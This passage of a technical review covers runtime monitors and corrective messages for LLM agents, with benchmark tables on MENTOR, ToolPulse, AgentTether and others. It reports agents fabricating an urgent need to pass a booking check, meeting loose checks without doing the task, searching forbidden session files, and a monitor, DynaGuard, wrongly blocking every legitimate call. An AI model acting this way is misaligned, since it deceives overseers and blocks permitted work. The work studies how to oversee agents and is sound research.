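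Reviewing every step is slow. With GPT-4o as the reviewer, Ta and colleagues found that the time for a single request rose from 1.3 to 7.9 seconds, and the time for a whole tau²-bench conversation rose from 159 to 384 seconds. Kev takes about 2.7 seconds per check on a rented GPU. *Think Before You Act* estimates that Kev costs less than a fifth of a cent per airline task, compared with about two cents for GPT-4.1 as the judge. These estimates exclude the cost of running the agent.

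None of the methods can make up for a vague request. *AutoDojo* found that, across ten defences, attacks succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was under-specified. If the support worker writes "sort out order 4417", she hasn't said whether she wants a refund, so a judge would be right to score the refund above zero, and a better judge wouldn't help.

### Does a judge share the agent's weaknesses?

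A judge model is also a language model, so it might miss the same mistakes that the agent makes. *Think Before You Act* provides a fairly direct test of this objection. On the airline tasks, several models took turns answering JevAct's questions, including the model that was acting as the agent. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded:

| Judge | GPT-4.1 as agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 as agent |
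|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 53.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 65.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.0% | 64.7% |

Each agent did slightly worse with itself as judge than with the other agent's model, but the largest difference was seven runs out of 150. Both did much better than with no monitor. This suggests that a model can catch some of its own mistakes when it has a specific question to answer, and the gain from GPT-4o reviewing its own calls on tau²-bench supports this. It doesn't show that a model can reliably judge itself in general, because the questions were narrow, another model had written them, and the code checks ran whichever model was judging.

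Different kinds of models can make the same mistakes. *Think Before You Act* cites Rao and Callison-Burch, who found that the errors of Jev, the decision model that Kev imitates, overlapped with those of ordinary judge models.

It may be a bigger problem for a judge to share the agent's information than its weaknesses. *AgentSentry* argues that checking whether an action fits the task can't establish which text led to the action, because either the user's request or a planted instruction could lead the agent to send the same email. AgentTether uses a judge from a different model family than the agent, but both read the same tool results. In task-based access control, the final judge sees only a short description of the task, which gives an attacker less opportunity to influence the judge. But another model writes that description from the whole conversation, including earlier tool results.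 If a forged delivery note claims that the customer has already agreed a refund with the shop, that model might add the refund to the task.

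## Tool results that carry a correction

When a monitor stops the refund for the late parcel, the harness must still return a tool result before the model can write its next step. This result can contain any text. A plain error message would be enough, but the harness can also use the result to explain what was wrong with the call and what to do instead.

This can change the agent's behaviour because of how the model produces a call. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text in its context, and then picks one. In a simplified form of the notation that Anand and colleagues use, the next call is a draw from

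```
π( next call | task, call 1, result 1, …, call n, result n )
```

where π is the agent. Retraining the model would change π itself. A correction leaves π alone and changes the most recent text, which is in front of the model when it chooses. After an order record that shows a late parcel, a refund may be fairly likely. After the same record and a reminder that the task covers only the address, it should be less likely. Its probability rarely falls to zero, though, so the monitor still has to check the next call.

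### Five ways to deliver it

Model developers divide the context into parts with different roles. The system role usually holds the standing instructions, the user role holds what a person has typed, and tool results have a role of their own. A correction can go into any of these, or it can add no text at all:

| Form | Where it goes | In the address task |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a reason | In place of the result of `issue_refund` | "Not run. The task covers only the delivery address on order 4417." |
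| Note on a real result | Below the order record from `get_order` | "Still to do: change the address, then tell the customer." |
| Separate message | After the result, in the system role | "A refund is outside this task. Go on with the address." |
| Message in the user's role | After the result, as if the support worker had typed it | "The address on order 4417 is still the old one. Please change it." |
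| Changed token probabilities | Nowhere in the text | The model can't write `issue_refund` and is more likely to write `update_address` |

Claude Code, the coding agent from Anthropic, supports the first form. As Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains, the program triggers an event called PreToolUse before each tool call and sends the call to any hook the user has set up for that tool. The hook can be a script, a web service, a tool on an MCP server or a question to a Claude model. An experimental version uses a second agent, which can read files before it decides. To stop the refund, a hook would return something like this:

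```
{ "hookSpecificOutput": {
    "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
    "permissionDecision": "deny",
    "permissionDecisionReason": "The task covers only the address
       on order 4417. Use update_address, then finish." } }
```

Claude Code then cancels the call and shows the model the reason. In Anthropic's example, a script stops a command that would delete a folder, and the only reason it gives is that a hook blocked something destructive. A developer who wants the agent to recover also has to include the next step in the reason.

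When a hook returns no decision, the call still goes through the ordinary permission checks. Anthropic warns that the filter that selects which shell commands reach a hook is best-effort, and recommends using the permission system to block anything the agent must never do.

These hooks can also rewrite a call before it runs, for example by changing order 4471 to 4417. That saves a pass through the loop. But if nobody tells the agent about the change, the wrong number stays in its context, and it may use 4471 again in its message to the customer.

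Adding a note to a real result doesn't require an extra pass either, because the tool has already run and returned the requested record. But the note makes the result longer and mixes the monitor's text with the shop's data. A label such as "Monitor:" helps separate them, although anyone who can write in the order record can type the same label.

The role given to a separate message may affect whether the agent follows it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that adds short reminders just before the model's next step. Early versions put them in the system role. Bui reports that agents followed the reminders noticeably more often once they were in the user role, and suggests that a system message late in a long conversation is easy for the model to overlook, while a user message looks like something that needs a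 response.

Bui gives no figures for this, and the design is inconsistent, since another part of the paper has OpenDev sending its advice on failed tool calls as system messages. The finding is plausible, but it's an engineer's observation about one product. Using the user's role also has the drawback of attributing words to the support worker that she never wrote.

### What the text can contain

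MENTOR, the monitor that turns a written procedure into temporal rules, has a fixed format for its refusals. Suppose the agent tries to change the address before looking up the order, which breaks rule A of the shop's procedure. In MENTOR's format, the agent would read:

```
[SHIELD] Blocked update_address(order_id="4417",
                                address="12 Mill Lane, Leeds").
- Policy rule for order 4417: Look up an order before
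  changing its address. (A)
First: get_order(order_id="4417")
```

The message identifies the call, quotes the rule the call broke and gives the missing step as a complete call that the agent can copy. If only an argument is wrong, the message gives the corrected call instead. MENTOR can quote the rule because it stores each formula with the manual sentence it came from.

When a call is allowed but some duties are still open, MENTOR runs it and adds a list of those duties to the result, along with a call that would make progress on one of them. After a successful `update_address`, the list would contain the duty to message the customer.

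A correction that states a rule without a next step can make things worse. The agents that invented an urgent reason to fly business class did so after the booking tool's error message said they needed one. The message was accurate, but the agents learned from it what to claim. MENTOR instead returned the same booking with the class changed to economy. An agent still made up an urgent need in one run, and MENTOR blocked that call too. A refusal from the shop that says "refunds require a request from the customer" carries the same risk. A safer refusal would say that the task doesn't include a refund and suggest the next call.

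Bui came to a similar view from failed tool calls. OpenDev at first responded to these with a general reminder to try again. It now sorts errors into six types, such as a missing file or a timeout, and gives separate advice for each. When an edit fails because a file has changed, the advice is to open the file again and redo the edit on the current version. Bui says this substantially improved recovery but, again, gives no figures.

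### What guidance adds to blocking

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, a set of procedural tasks that they had built themselves. It has four domains. One task in Operations is to install software after a security scan, and one in Sneaky Sasquatch is to treat a patient at a clinic. The other two domains are adapted from the retail and airline tasks in tau²-bench. The table gives Pass^5, which counts only tasks that succeed in all five runs:

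| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations (47 tasks) | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch (43 tasks) | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail (57 tasks) | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline (44 tasks) | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

All eight scores rose, but some only slightly. The standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so Haiku's rise from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks could easily be chance. Its single-run success rate on those tasks rose more, from 29% to 41%, so MENTOR apparently helped Haiku solve more of them some of the time, but not every time. On the airline tasks, Haiku's single-run success rate stayed at 67%, but it became more consistent across runs.

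However, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in five runs fell in five of the eight cases. Most of these drops were small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.4 mini fell from 95% to 86% on Sneaky Sasquatch. One possible explanation is a mistake in the translated rules, which would block the right route in every run.

Anand and colleagues also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, Progent and a third monitor, DynaGuard, which is a language model trained to judge each call. The agents used four models whose weights are public: Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. MENTOR came in two versions, one that only returned text and one that also changed token probabilities. The last column is a simple average over the four models and four domains:

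| Monitor | Gemma 4 on Operations, all five runs correct | All models and domains, single run correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 46% |
| DynaGuard | 28% | 36% |
| Progent | 47% | 46% |
| AgentSpec | 62% | 51% |
| MENTOR, text only | 72% | 65% |
| MENTOR, text and probabilities | 57% | 63% |

Agents performed worse with DynaGuard than with no monitor. In one airline run, for example, Gemma 4 had to book an economy flight, and DynaGuard blocked all 50 of its calls, including simple lookups. Each time, the stated reason was that the agent first had to get the user's confirmation. This was wrong, because the manual requires confirmation only for certain tasks. Gemma 4 had no way to meet the demand, and DynaGuard didn't offer a permitted next step. It kept returning the same explanation because it had no access to the calls it had already blocked.

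Given runs like this, guidance probably explains part of MENTOR's lead, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Progent's rules check only each call's own arguments, not earlier results, so it would have struggled with these tasks whatever its messages said. AgentSpec is the closest comparison, because its rules can use earlier results and Anand and colleagues wrote them with the same translation process as MENTOR's. But MENTOR also tracks open duties and uses a language model to interpret free text, whereas AgentSpec had to rely on keywords. With one model, Qwen3.6, AgentSpec did slightly better than MENTOR's text version on Operations (84% against 79% in single runs) and retail (51% against 49%). The cleanest test of guidance would be to run MENTOR without its suggestions.

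MENTOR had an advantage on MANTRA because the same group built both. AgentOrca, a test set from other researchers, is better evidence. With the text version, Gemma 4's Pass^5 on AgentOrca rose from 33% to 80% on banking tasks and from 15% to 82% on healthcare tasks.

Returning the text adds little delay. On Operations, Gemma 4 took 0.64 seconds per call on its own, 0.75 seconds with MENTOR's text version, and 34 seconds with Progent.

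### Changing the probabilities instead

A suggestion only helps if the agent acts on it. In one clinic task, the agent had to check what food was in stock and then give some to a patient with low magnesium. Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion parameters, tried to give the patient milk without checking the stock. MENTOR blocked the call and suggested `check_inventory`. Llama made several other calls, tried the milk again and ended the run without treating the patient.

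For cases like this, MENTOR has a version that acts while the model is writing. It changes the probability p of each possible next token t:

```
new p(t) = 0               if t can lead only to unsafe calls
         = p(t) + 0.5 × b  if t continues a progressing call
         = p(t)            otherwise
```

It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The counter b starts at 1 and rises with every step in which the agent doesn't make the progressing call, so the push gets stronger. Take the start of the address task, with invented probabilities and each tool name treated as a single token:

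| Next call | Original probability | After the change | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| `update_address` | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| `get_order` | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| `issue_refund` | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The agent can no longer change the address before the lookup and will probably look up the order. But the refund has become slightly more likely, because none of the shop's four rules mentions refunds.

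Real tool names often take several tokens and can begin the same way, as `book_flight` and `book_train` do. MENTOR therefore removes a token only if every call it could lead to is unsafe. It handles each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of values can still get through. To catch these, it also checks the finished call and returns the usual text.

In the clinic task, Llama could no longer write the call that gave the milk. It checked the stock, found cheese and treated the patient. The same version also raised Llama's Pass^5 in all four domains:

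| Domain | Llama 3.1 with text only | Llama 3.1 with text and changed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 21% | 38% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 9% | 42% |
| Retail | 18% | 30% |
| Airline | 36% | 57% |

The text may not have helped Llama on Sneaky Sasquatch. Llama scored 9% with the text, but Anand and colleagues report two different scores for it without a monitor, 7% in one table and 21% in another, so 9% could be a small gain or a loss.

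Weak models do not always need the stronger method, which changes the model's probabilities as well as adding text. On AgentOrca, unmonitored Llama had a Pass^5 (the share of tasks completed in all five runs) of 0%. Text alone raised it to 76% on banking and 85% on healthcare, but changing the probabilities as well lowered these scores to 43% and 59%. The larger and more capable Qwen3.6 fell from 39% to 18% on retail when MENTOR changed its probabilities.

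One reason may be that the push makes agents call more tools. On the airline tasks, Llama proposed an average of 6 calls per task with text only and 28 with the changed probabilities. The method also needs access to token probabilities while the model is writing, and developers must adapt the method to each model's format for tool calls. Anand and colleagues tested only the text version on GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5, which run on their developers' servers.

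### A test on library renewals

The documentation for Strands Agents describes corrections as an alternative to long prompts that contain every rule. The developer writes small checks that return the relevant rule when the agent is about to break it. These steering monitors can also examine the model's final answer. If the answer fails, the harness discards it and the model tries again with the guidance in its context. In the shop, this would catch an agent that was about to report success without having told the customer.

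The main evidence for steering comes from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which develops Strands Agents and ran the test itself. In the test, published as Strands Agents' *How Steering Hooks Achieved 100% Agent Accuracy Where Prompts and Workflows Failed*, an agent used five tools to renew library books. It had to check that nobody had recalled the book, use the borrower's real card number, limit renewals to 30 days, send a confirmation and keep an encouraging tone.

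There were six scenarios, such as a recalled book, a wrong card number or a user who asked the agent to be rude. AWS ran each one 100 times with five versions of the agent, which makes 600 runs per version:

| Version | Runs passed | Average input tokens | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 15.7% | 1,870 | 401 |
| Short instructions | 82.5% | 2,329 | 430 |
| Detailed written procedure | 99.8% | 9,879 | 459 |
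| Steering | 100% | 3,346 | 598 |
| Fixed workflow | 80.8% | 3,116 | 1,125 |

With short instructions, most of the agent's failures came from leaving out a step. It skipped the recall check in 43% of the failed runs and the confirmation in 40%. A monitor can easily catch these faults because the record shows which calls the agent has made. If the agent tried to renew a book without checking it first, a few lines of code cancelled the call and returned an instruction to use `get_book_status` and then retry. If the agent used a wrong card number, the guidance included the right one.

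The headline comparison makes steering look better than it was. The fixed workflow, which took the agent through set steps, failed almost every run of one scenario, where the user only asked which books they had, but passed 96.6% of the runs in the other five. The detailed procedure failed once in 600 runs, so steering was hardly more accurate than good written instructions. Steering's main advantage over them was that it used about a third as many input tokens.

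The 600 runs behind the perfect score were repeats of six situations, chosen by the developer who wrote the checks. A separate AWS product enforced the 30-day limit, so steering alone didn't achieve the result. In the published code, the recall check accepts any earlier successful status check, even one for a different book. A check written this way for the shop would let the agent look up order 4471 and then change the address on order 4417. MENTOR avoids this by tracking each order or route separately.

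### Choosing the moment

A correction can also come before the agent makes a mistake, if the harness detects a situation where mistakes are likely. OpenDev checks for eight such situations after each round of tool calls and adds the matching reminder when it finds one. The situations include a failed call that the agent hasn't retried, five or more reads in a row, a second attempt at something the user refused, and an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list. Bui adopted this design because agents began to neglect their standing instructions in sessions of more than about 15 tool calls.

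Reminders can cause problems too. Some early ones appeared on every pass, and the agent got stuck responding to them. OpenDev now limits reminders about unfinished items to two and advice on the same error to three, then lets the agent's decision stand. That seems sensible for a to-do list, where the agent may have a good reason to stop. It would be a poor rule for the refund, where the monitor should keep blocking the call even after it stops explaining why.

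Vectr, the system in *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha, 2026), instead ties notes to particular cues. Each note holds a fact that a coding agent might need, and it can have a trigger, such as a file. When the agent first touches that file, a Claude Code hook adds the note to its context. The trigger is an ordinary rule, so no model has to decide whether the note is relevant. The note is labeled as AI-recorded, with an instruction to verify it and a warning if the file has changed since it was recorded. The shop could attach "address changes have no effect after dispatch" to `update_address` in the same way.

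Saha tested whether agents would look up such notes by themselves. Claude Sonnet 5 had a store of four useful notes, tools for reading them and instructions to do so, but it never used them in 114 turns. In two runs with hooks, the note tied to a file arrived when the agent first touched the file, and 75 checks of the triggers produced no false alarms. This is good evidence that the delivery works. The study doesn't show that the notes improved the code, because all twelve graded runs passed their tests, with or without notes.

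The same hooks can restore information that the agent has lost. When a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, and the agent loses anything the summary leaves out. Saha gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten made-up facts at the start of a very long task, deleted the source and forced 108 summaries. The facts were missing from 106 of them, including the first. The other two contained the facts only because one of the agent's own searches had happened to bring them back.

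In a second run, a hook successfully added the facts again after each of 138 summaries. That run cost 36% more, partly because Saha had to limit how much the agent could read at once.

Both agents listed all ten facts in their final reports, but the agent without the hook found them by using shell commands to search the harness's saved session files, which every stage of its instructions had forbidden. With only one run of each kind, the result is weak evidence of how often agents would do the same, but it shows that losing information can itself lead to drift.

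An agent can lose a correction as easily as any other fact in its context. If the harness summarises the shop agent's work from the morning, the summary may leave out why order 4417 should get no refund. The parcel will still be late, so the agent may propose the refund again the next time it opens the record. The monitor therefore has to keep the rule outside the agent's context and be ready to send the correction again.

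## How agents respond to a correction

Once a correction is in the agent's context, the agent can respond in four ways. Suppose the monitor blocks the refund for the late parcel and tells the agent that the task covers only the delivery address:

| Response | What the agent does next |
|---|---|
| It stops the flagged behaviour | Drops the refund, but finishes without changing the address |
| It fixes the cause | Drops the refund, changes the address and tells the customer |
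| It returns to the behaviour later | Changes the address, then proposes the refund again |
| It does something unintended | Writes to the customer and promises her a refund |

One run can include several of these. The support worker gets what she asked for only if the agent fixes the cause. But the shop pays no refund in any of the four cases as long as the monitor keeps blocking the call, so a monitor that counted only blocked refunds would score all four as successes.

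### Stopping and fixing

*Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (Yang, Liu and Sun, 2026) measured stopping and fixing separately. Its monitor, ToolPulse, runs at both hooks of a coding agent and adds a message when it detects one of five faults. The agent tried to repair 90 bugs in Python, C++ and Java with each of three models, once without ToolPulse and once with each of four kinds of message. This produced 1,350 trajectories, 1,080 of them with ToolPulse.

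A second language model, Kimi-K3, judged most of the alarms. It read up to eight steps before each alarm and three after, then decided whether the alarm was genuine, whether the behaviour stopped, and whether the agent dealt with the underlying difficulty. Fixed rules made these judgments for the two simplest faults, and counted every alarm for those faults as genuine.

| Fault | Genuine alarms | Agent stopped | Agent also fixed the cause |
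|---|---|---|---|
| Same call three times in a row | 164 | 80 (49%) | 20 (12%) |
| Editing a file before opening it | 86 | 67 (78%) | 41 (48%) |
| Repeating a cycle of steps | 29 | 19 (66%) | 19 (66%) |
| Long stretch of near-identical work | 1,134 | 715 (63%) | 699 (62%) |
| Same error again, with no attempt to recover | 110 | 100 (91%) | 100 (91%) |

Cycles, near-identical work and repeated errors are detours that develop over several steps. Agents fixed the cause after 61.6 to 90.9% of the genuine alarms for these detours. When they stopped a detour, they nearly always fixed its cause too.

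Repeated calls seem much harder to correct than detours. Agents stopped repeating calls after about half of the alarms, and in 60 of those 80 cases they began repeating calls again later in the run. But Yang and colleagues tracked repeated calls to the end of the run, and detours for only three steps after the alarm, so an agent that returned to its detour on the fourth step would still count as having corrected it.

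Of the 1,841 alarms for near-identical work, Kimi-K3 rejected 700 (38%) as false, and the true share is probably higher. A human expert who checked 100 of Kimi-K3's judgements agreed with 98 of them on how the agent had responded, but only 87 on whether the alarm was genuine. In 12 of the 13 disagreements about whether the alarm was genuine, Kimi-K3 had accepted an alarm that the expert considered false.

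The response rates also don't measure the messages' effect, because agents often stop repeating calls without being told. In a pilot study with 30 Python bugs, an agent without a monitor made the same call twice in a row on three occasions, and each time it moved on to something else at the next step. With reminders, agents using the same model moved on immediately in 58 to 89% of cases. There were too few cases to show that reminders did harm, but because of these results, Yang and colleagues chose to wait for the third identical call before stepping in.

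Most of these faults are wasted effort rather than drift. A coding agent that runs the same search three times is still on its task and has no reason to prefer that search to something more useful. An agent that proposes a refund for a late parcel may have a reason to propose it again, so it could be harder to correct.

### Short reminders and longer advice

The shortest of the four kinds of message stated only what had happened, for example that the agent had called a tool with the same arguments in three consecutive steps. The second added fixed advice, such as to examine the previous result before trying again. The third combined the short message and the tool result in JSON. For the fourth, a fast language model read the recent steps and recommended a next action.

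The table gives the share of genuine alarms after which the agent fixed the cause:

| Message | All five faults | Near-identical work | Editing a file before opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 158 of 233 (68%) | 118 of 169 (70%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Reminder with fixed advice | 141 of 238 (59%) | 96 of 162 (59%) | 11 of 14 (79%) |
| Reminder in JSON | 152 of 289 (53%) | 106 of 171 (62%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
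| Advice from a second model | 428 of 763 (56%) | 379 of 632 (60%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

Short reminders did best overall, though part of their lead comes from the mix of faults. Agents that received JSON messages set off 68 alarms for repeated calls, the fault they were least likely to fix, compared with 16 for agents that received short reminders. Without repeated calls, short reminders still lead, but by less, with a rate of 71% compared with 64%, 67% and 59% for the other three message types.

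This seems to conflict with the results for MENTOR, which gives the agent a complete call to copy and raised success in most tests. The difference may come from how much information the monitor has. MENTOR works out the next step from the written procedure. ToolPulse's fixed advice for near-identical work is only to assess whether progress has stalled and, if so, change strategy, which the agent could have worked out from the reminder. Fixed advice did better when it named a definite step, opening the file before editing it, but the difference (11 of 14 against 9 of 16) could easily be chance. In the shop example, "the task covers only the address" may be enough after a refund, while a missing lookup calls for the exact `get_order` call.

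Advice from the second model took extra computation and had no consistent benefit. It also coincided with 1,124 alarms for near-identical work, compared with about 240 for each of the other messages. Most of these alarms came in unbroken runs of up to 30 steps, while the other messages never produced two in a row. The difference is so sharp that it may reflect how the software repeated its alarms more than how the agents behaved.

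### Why better behaviour may not solve more tasks

The agents' repairs hardly improved. Without ToolPulse, the agent produced a working repair for 101 of the 270 combinations of model and bug. With the four kinds of message, in the order of the table, it produced 105, 104, 99 and 103.

One reason is that the faults weren't always what kept the agent from solving the task. An agent that breaks out of a loop still has to find the bug and repair it correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repaired 38 of the 90 bugs without help and Qwen3.6-27B repaired 35, even though ToolPulse detected near-identical work almost twice as often with DeepSeek (3.4 times per 100 steps against 1.8). In the shop, an agent that stops calling `get_order` repeatedly will still fail if it then changes the address on order 4471.

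Other loops would have ended anyway, so the reminder at most saved time. StateMirror's results fit this explanation, because blocking faulty calls saved time but didn't help agents solve more tasks. With ToolPulse, agents used fewer tokens in some settings, but most of the estimates are also compatible with no change.

With short reminders, agents repaired 15 bugs that they had failed to repair without them, but failed on 11 that they had repaired without them, so the losses offset most of the gains. Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain many of these gains and losses. But some of the losses may be real, since a reminder triggered by a false alarm can interrupt work that was going well.

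### Guidance that wears off

An agent can also follow a correction at first and break it later. The pilot study by Yang and colleagues includes a comparison with unassisted runs. They used the same detector to look for loops in runs with and without reminders, and counted how often it found another loop later in the run:

| Model | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32 of 36 (89%) | 21 of 28 (75%) |
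| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 16 of 19 (84%) | 13 of 17 (76%) |

Reminders may have helped a little, but most agents got into another loop either way.

*AgentTether* measured how long agents follow guidance that they receive only once. The system of the same name finds the decision that caused a run to fail and puts written guidance at the start of a second attempt. The researchers picked out the specific instructions in each piece of guidance, such as a tool to avoid or a missing step to include, then checked the agent's calls in order until one broke an instruction.

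Across 173 repeat attempts, 99% of agents followed the guidance immediately after receiving it, and 71% still did at step 5. The share fell below 50% at step 13, and as early as step 8 in banking tasks, which are long and have many rules.

The researchers attribute the decline to the guidance slipping out of the agent's effective attention as the context grows. The figures don't establish this, because an agent that broke one instruction was counted as having abandoned the guidance for the rest of the run, so the curve could only fall. Even if the guidance never faded, a constant 6% risk of breaking an instruction at each step would leave 73% of agents following it at step 5 and 45% at step 13, which is close to the actual results. Either way, one message at the start isn't enough for a long task.

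### Keeping a correction active

AgentTether therefore also has a live part, which monitors the second attempt and repeats the guidance when the agent departs from that guidance. Suppose the shop's agent changed the address on its first attempt but never told the customer. The guidance for the second attempt might be to send a message after the change and to issue no refunds. The live part works in three steps, called check, decide and inject.

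In the check step, AgentTether looks for four kinds of trouble after each tool result, and again whenever the agent writes ordinary text:

| Check | What it looks for | In the second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | The same call with identical arguments | Another `get_order` on 4417 |
| Drift | A high score for distance from the task and the guidance | Reading the customer's old orders |
| Expected actions | A destructive action that the guidance doesn't call for | `issue_refund` |
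| Overdue steps | A required action still missing late in the run | No message to the customer yet |

The check for overdue steps needs at least five earlier steps and five tool calls before it produces a reminder. That is more than an address correction takes, so the shop would probably have to lower the limit.

The decide step guards against over-correction in three ways. AgentTether intervenes only if a check has found a specific problem and the guidance, or its record of earlier attempts, supports the correction. It waits between interventions, drops duplicate reminders and limits overdue-step reminders to three per run. It also chooses the least disruptive response. After the agent has made an expected change, such as the new address, AgentTether intervenes only to break loops. Once the agent has done everything the guidance requires, it stops intervening.

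In the inject step, AgentTether usually adds the correction to the tool result. If the agent is about to end the run too early, AgentTether uses a stronger method, adding a message in the user's role and making the agent continue. The correction names the kind of action that is wrong or missing but leaves out exact values, so the agent has to work out the right call instead of copying an answer. In the shop, the agent might read that it still has to tell the customer, but not what to write or which customer number to use.

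Nanda and colleagues built Wink for coding agents. According to Yang and colleagues, Wink inspects the trajectory at fixed intervals while the agent continues to work, and adds guidance when its assessment is ready. They cite its production-scale evaluation as support for correcting agents during a run, but point out that a new problem can go uncorrected between inspections. That delay is tolerable when an agent is editing unreleased code, but an agent issuing a refund could send the money before the next inspection.

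### Repairing runs that have failed

The researchers tested AgentTether on 261 tau-bench tasks from a shop, an airline and a bank. The agent, Qwen3.7-max, failed 123 of them on its first attempt, 83 of those in banking. It then had up to three more attempts at each failed task, with different kinds of help:

| Help between attempts | All failed tasks repaired (of 123) | Banking tasks repaired (of 83) |
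|---|---|---|
| None (blind retry) | 53 (43.09%) | 22 (27%) |
| The evaluator's verdict on the last attempt | 48 (39.02%) | 17 (20%) |
| The agent's own reflection | 55 (44.72%) | 22 (27%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis only | 74 (60.16%) | 39 (47%) |
| Diagnosis and live intervention | 85 (69.11%) | 49 (59%) |

The full system repaired 69% of the tasks, but simply trying again repaired 43%, so a large part of the system's result isn't due to correction. Telling the agent how its last attempt had failed was no better than telling it nothing. In banking, the first required step that the agent got wrong came a median of four required steps before the end, and more errors usually followed. The outcome alone therefore gives little indication of where to change course.

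Live intervention seems to have helped mainly in banking, where it repaired 13 tasks that diagnosis alone did not and failed on 3 that diagnosis alone had repaired. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.021). It helped with one shop task and hurt none, and it helped with two airline tasks and hurt two. In banking, live intervention raised the repair rate by 12 points with Qwen3.7-max as the agent and by 4.7 points with GPT-5.4. The researchers suggest that GPT-5.4 needed live intervention less because it followed the guidance more closely.

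An agent may fix one error on its second attempt and make a new one, so AgentTether keeps a record between attempts of which problems the agent has fixed and which remain. Removing this record from the full system lowered the share of tasks it repaired from 69% to 52%.

AgentTether intervenes only in tasks where the first attempt has already failed, and in these tests the benchmark identified those failures. The shop would have no benchmark, so if the agent changed the address on the wrong order, the shop might not find out until a customer complained. A second attempt couldn't bring back a parcel already delivered to the wrong house. The results also don't show how the same interventions would affect a first attempt that was going well.

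### Training on reminders

If agents keep needing the same reminders, developers could train them to behave as if the reminders were there. Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tried this in *OPRD* with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open coding model. This method changes the model itself instead of adding a correction to its context.

The method uses two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. The student attempts a coding task without reminders. If its run passes the tests, the student trains on that run. If the run fails, software reviews it and writes two kinds of reminders. A global reminder turns the final test results into guidance for the whole run. A local reminder concerns one tool result, such as an error message that the student ignored, and applies only to the next step.

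The teacher then reads the student's failed run with the reminders added. It doesn't attempt the task again. At each point, it computes how probable each next token would be given the reminders, and the student trains to match those probabilities without seeing them:

```
loss on a failed run = average over the student's tokens of
        KL( student without reminders ‖ teacher with reminders )
```

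KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. Take an invented choice between two calls after an order record that shows a late parcel. The student gives `issue_refund` a probability of 0.30 and `update_address` 0.70, while the teacher, which has read a reminder about the task's scope, gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is

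```
0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.02) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.98) ≈ 0.58
```

If training lowers the student's probability of a refund to 0.05, the divergence falls to about 0.02. This form of the measure gives the most weight to tokens the student is likely to produce, so training concentrates on mistakes the student would make.

Luo and colleagues counted errors such as ignoring tool feedback or changing code without evidence that it needed changing. The original model made 446 of these errors and the trained model made 222, with no reminders at run time. The share of tasks solved rose by an average of 11.3 points across three versions of SWE-bench.

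Not all of this gain comes from the reminders. Luo and colleagues compared the final model with the original, which had none of their training, and before the reminder stage they had also trained the model on 8,000 successful coding runs and 2,000 examples of following reminders. Training also suits some corrections better than others. A developer can teach a model to read error messages, because that is useful in almost every task. But whether order 4417 should get a refund depends on what the support worker asked for that morning, so the shop would still need a monitor that is given the task.

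### Repeating a blocked call

The simplest unintended response is to repeat the blocked call. In the flight task that Anand and colleagues describe, where DynaGuard wrongly blocked 50 calls, Gemma 4 kept repeating the same three lookups. The harness told it to finish after 45 calls, but it went back to the lookups until it reached the step limit. It never booked the flight or ended the run properly. In another task, DynaGuard kept an agent from finishing because it did not detect that the agent had already archived a report.

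This can use up many calls. On the Operations tasks, Llama 3.1 proposed an average of 4.8 calls per task without a monitor and 18.1 with DynaGuard.

In the flight example, the monitor permitted no call that would have advanced the task, so rewording the correction wouldn't have helped unless the monitor also changed its verdict. Other agents repeat a blocked call even when the correction offers a usable alternative. Llama 3.1 often did this on SOP-Bench, where MENTOR's messages included a suitable next call, and it did better when MENTOR also changed the model's token probabilities. The two problems look the same in a log, but fixing the first requires changing the monitor, while fixing the second requires a stronger form of correction or a more capable agent.

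### Satisfying the monitor instead of the task

An agent can learn what to claim from a correction that states a condition. In the clearest documented case, a booking tool's rejection prompted an agent to invent an "urgent business need" for a business-class flight. A monitor's refusal could carry the same information. A judge model doesn't reliably catch the false claim. DynaGuard blocked it in 10 runs and allowed it in 2.

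An agent can pass a loose check without lying. Any message to the customer satisfies rule C of the shop's procedure, so an agent could send "Hello" and finish without mentioning the new address. To prevent this, the monitor would have to check that the message contains the address, and preferably that it matches the one now in the order record. Agents can also evade a monitor deliberately, by hiding or disguising what they do.

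### Following a misplaced correction

An agent may also follow a correction that it would have done better to ignore. In the pilot study by Yang and colleagues, one task required pytest, a program for running Python tests, which wasn't installed. Without a monitor, the agent installed it. With a monitor, the agent received a message after the error, telling it to think about the cause before its next move. It then tried to write other code to work around the problem, and installed pytest only after several more failures.

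The message was accurate, but the agent didn't need it. Errors are a normal part of repairing software, and programmers often cause one on purpose to confirm that a bug exists. ToolPulse now waits until the same error has occurred twice with no change to the program or its environment in between. The agent's response is a single case, and it might have taken the longer route anyway. Agents' responses to the hundreds of false alarms in the main study would be better evidence, but Yang and colleagues don't report them.

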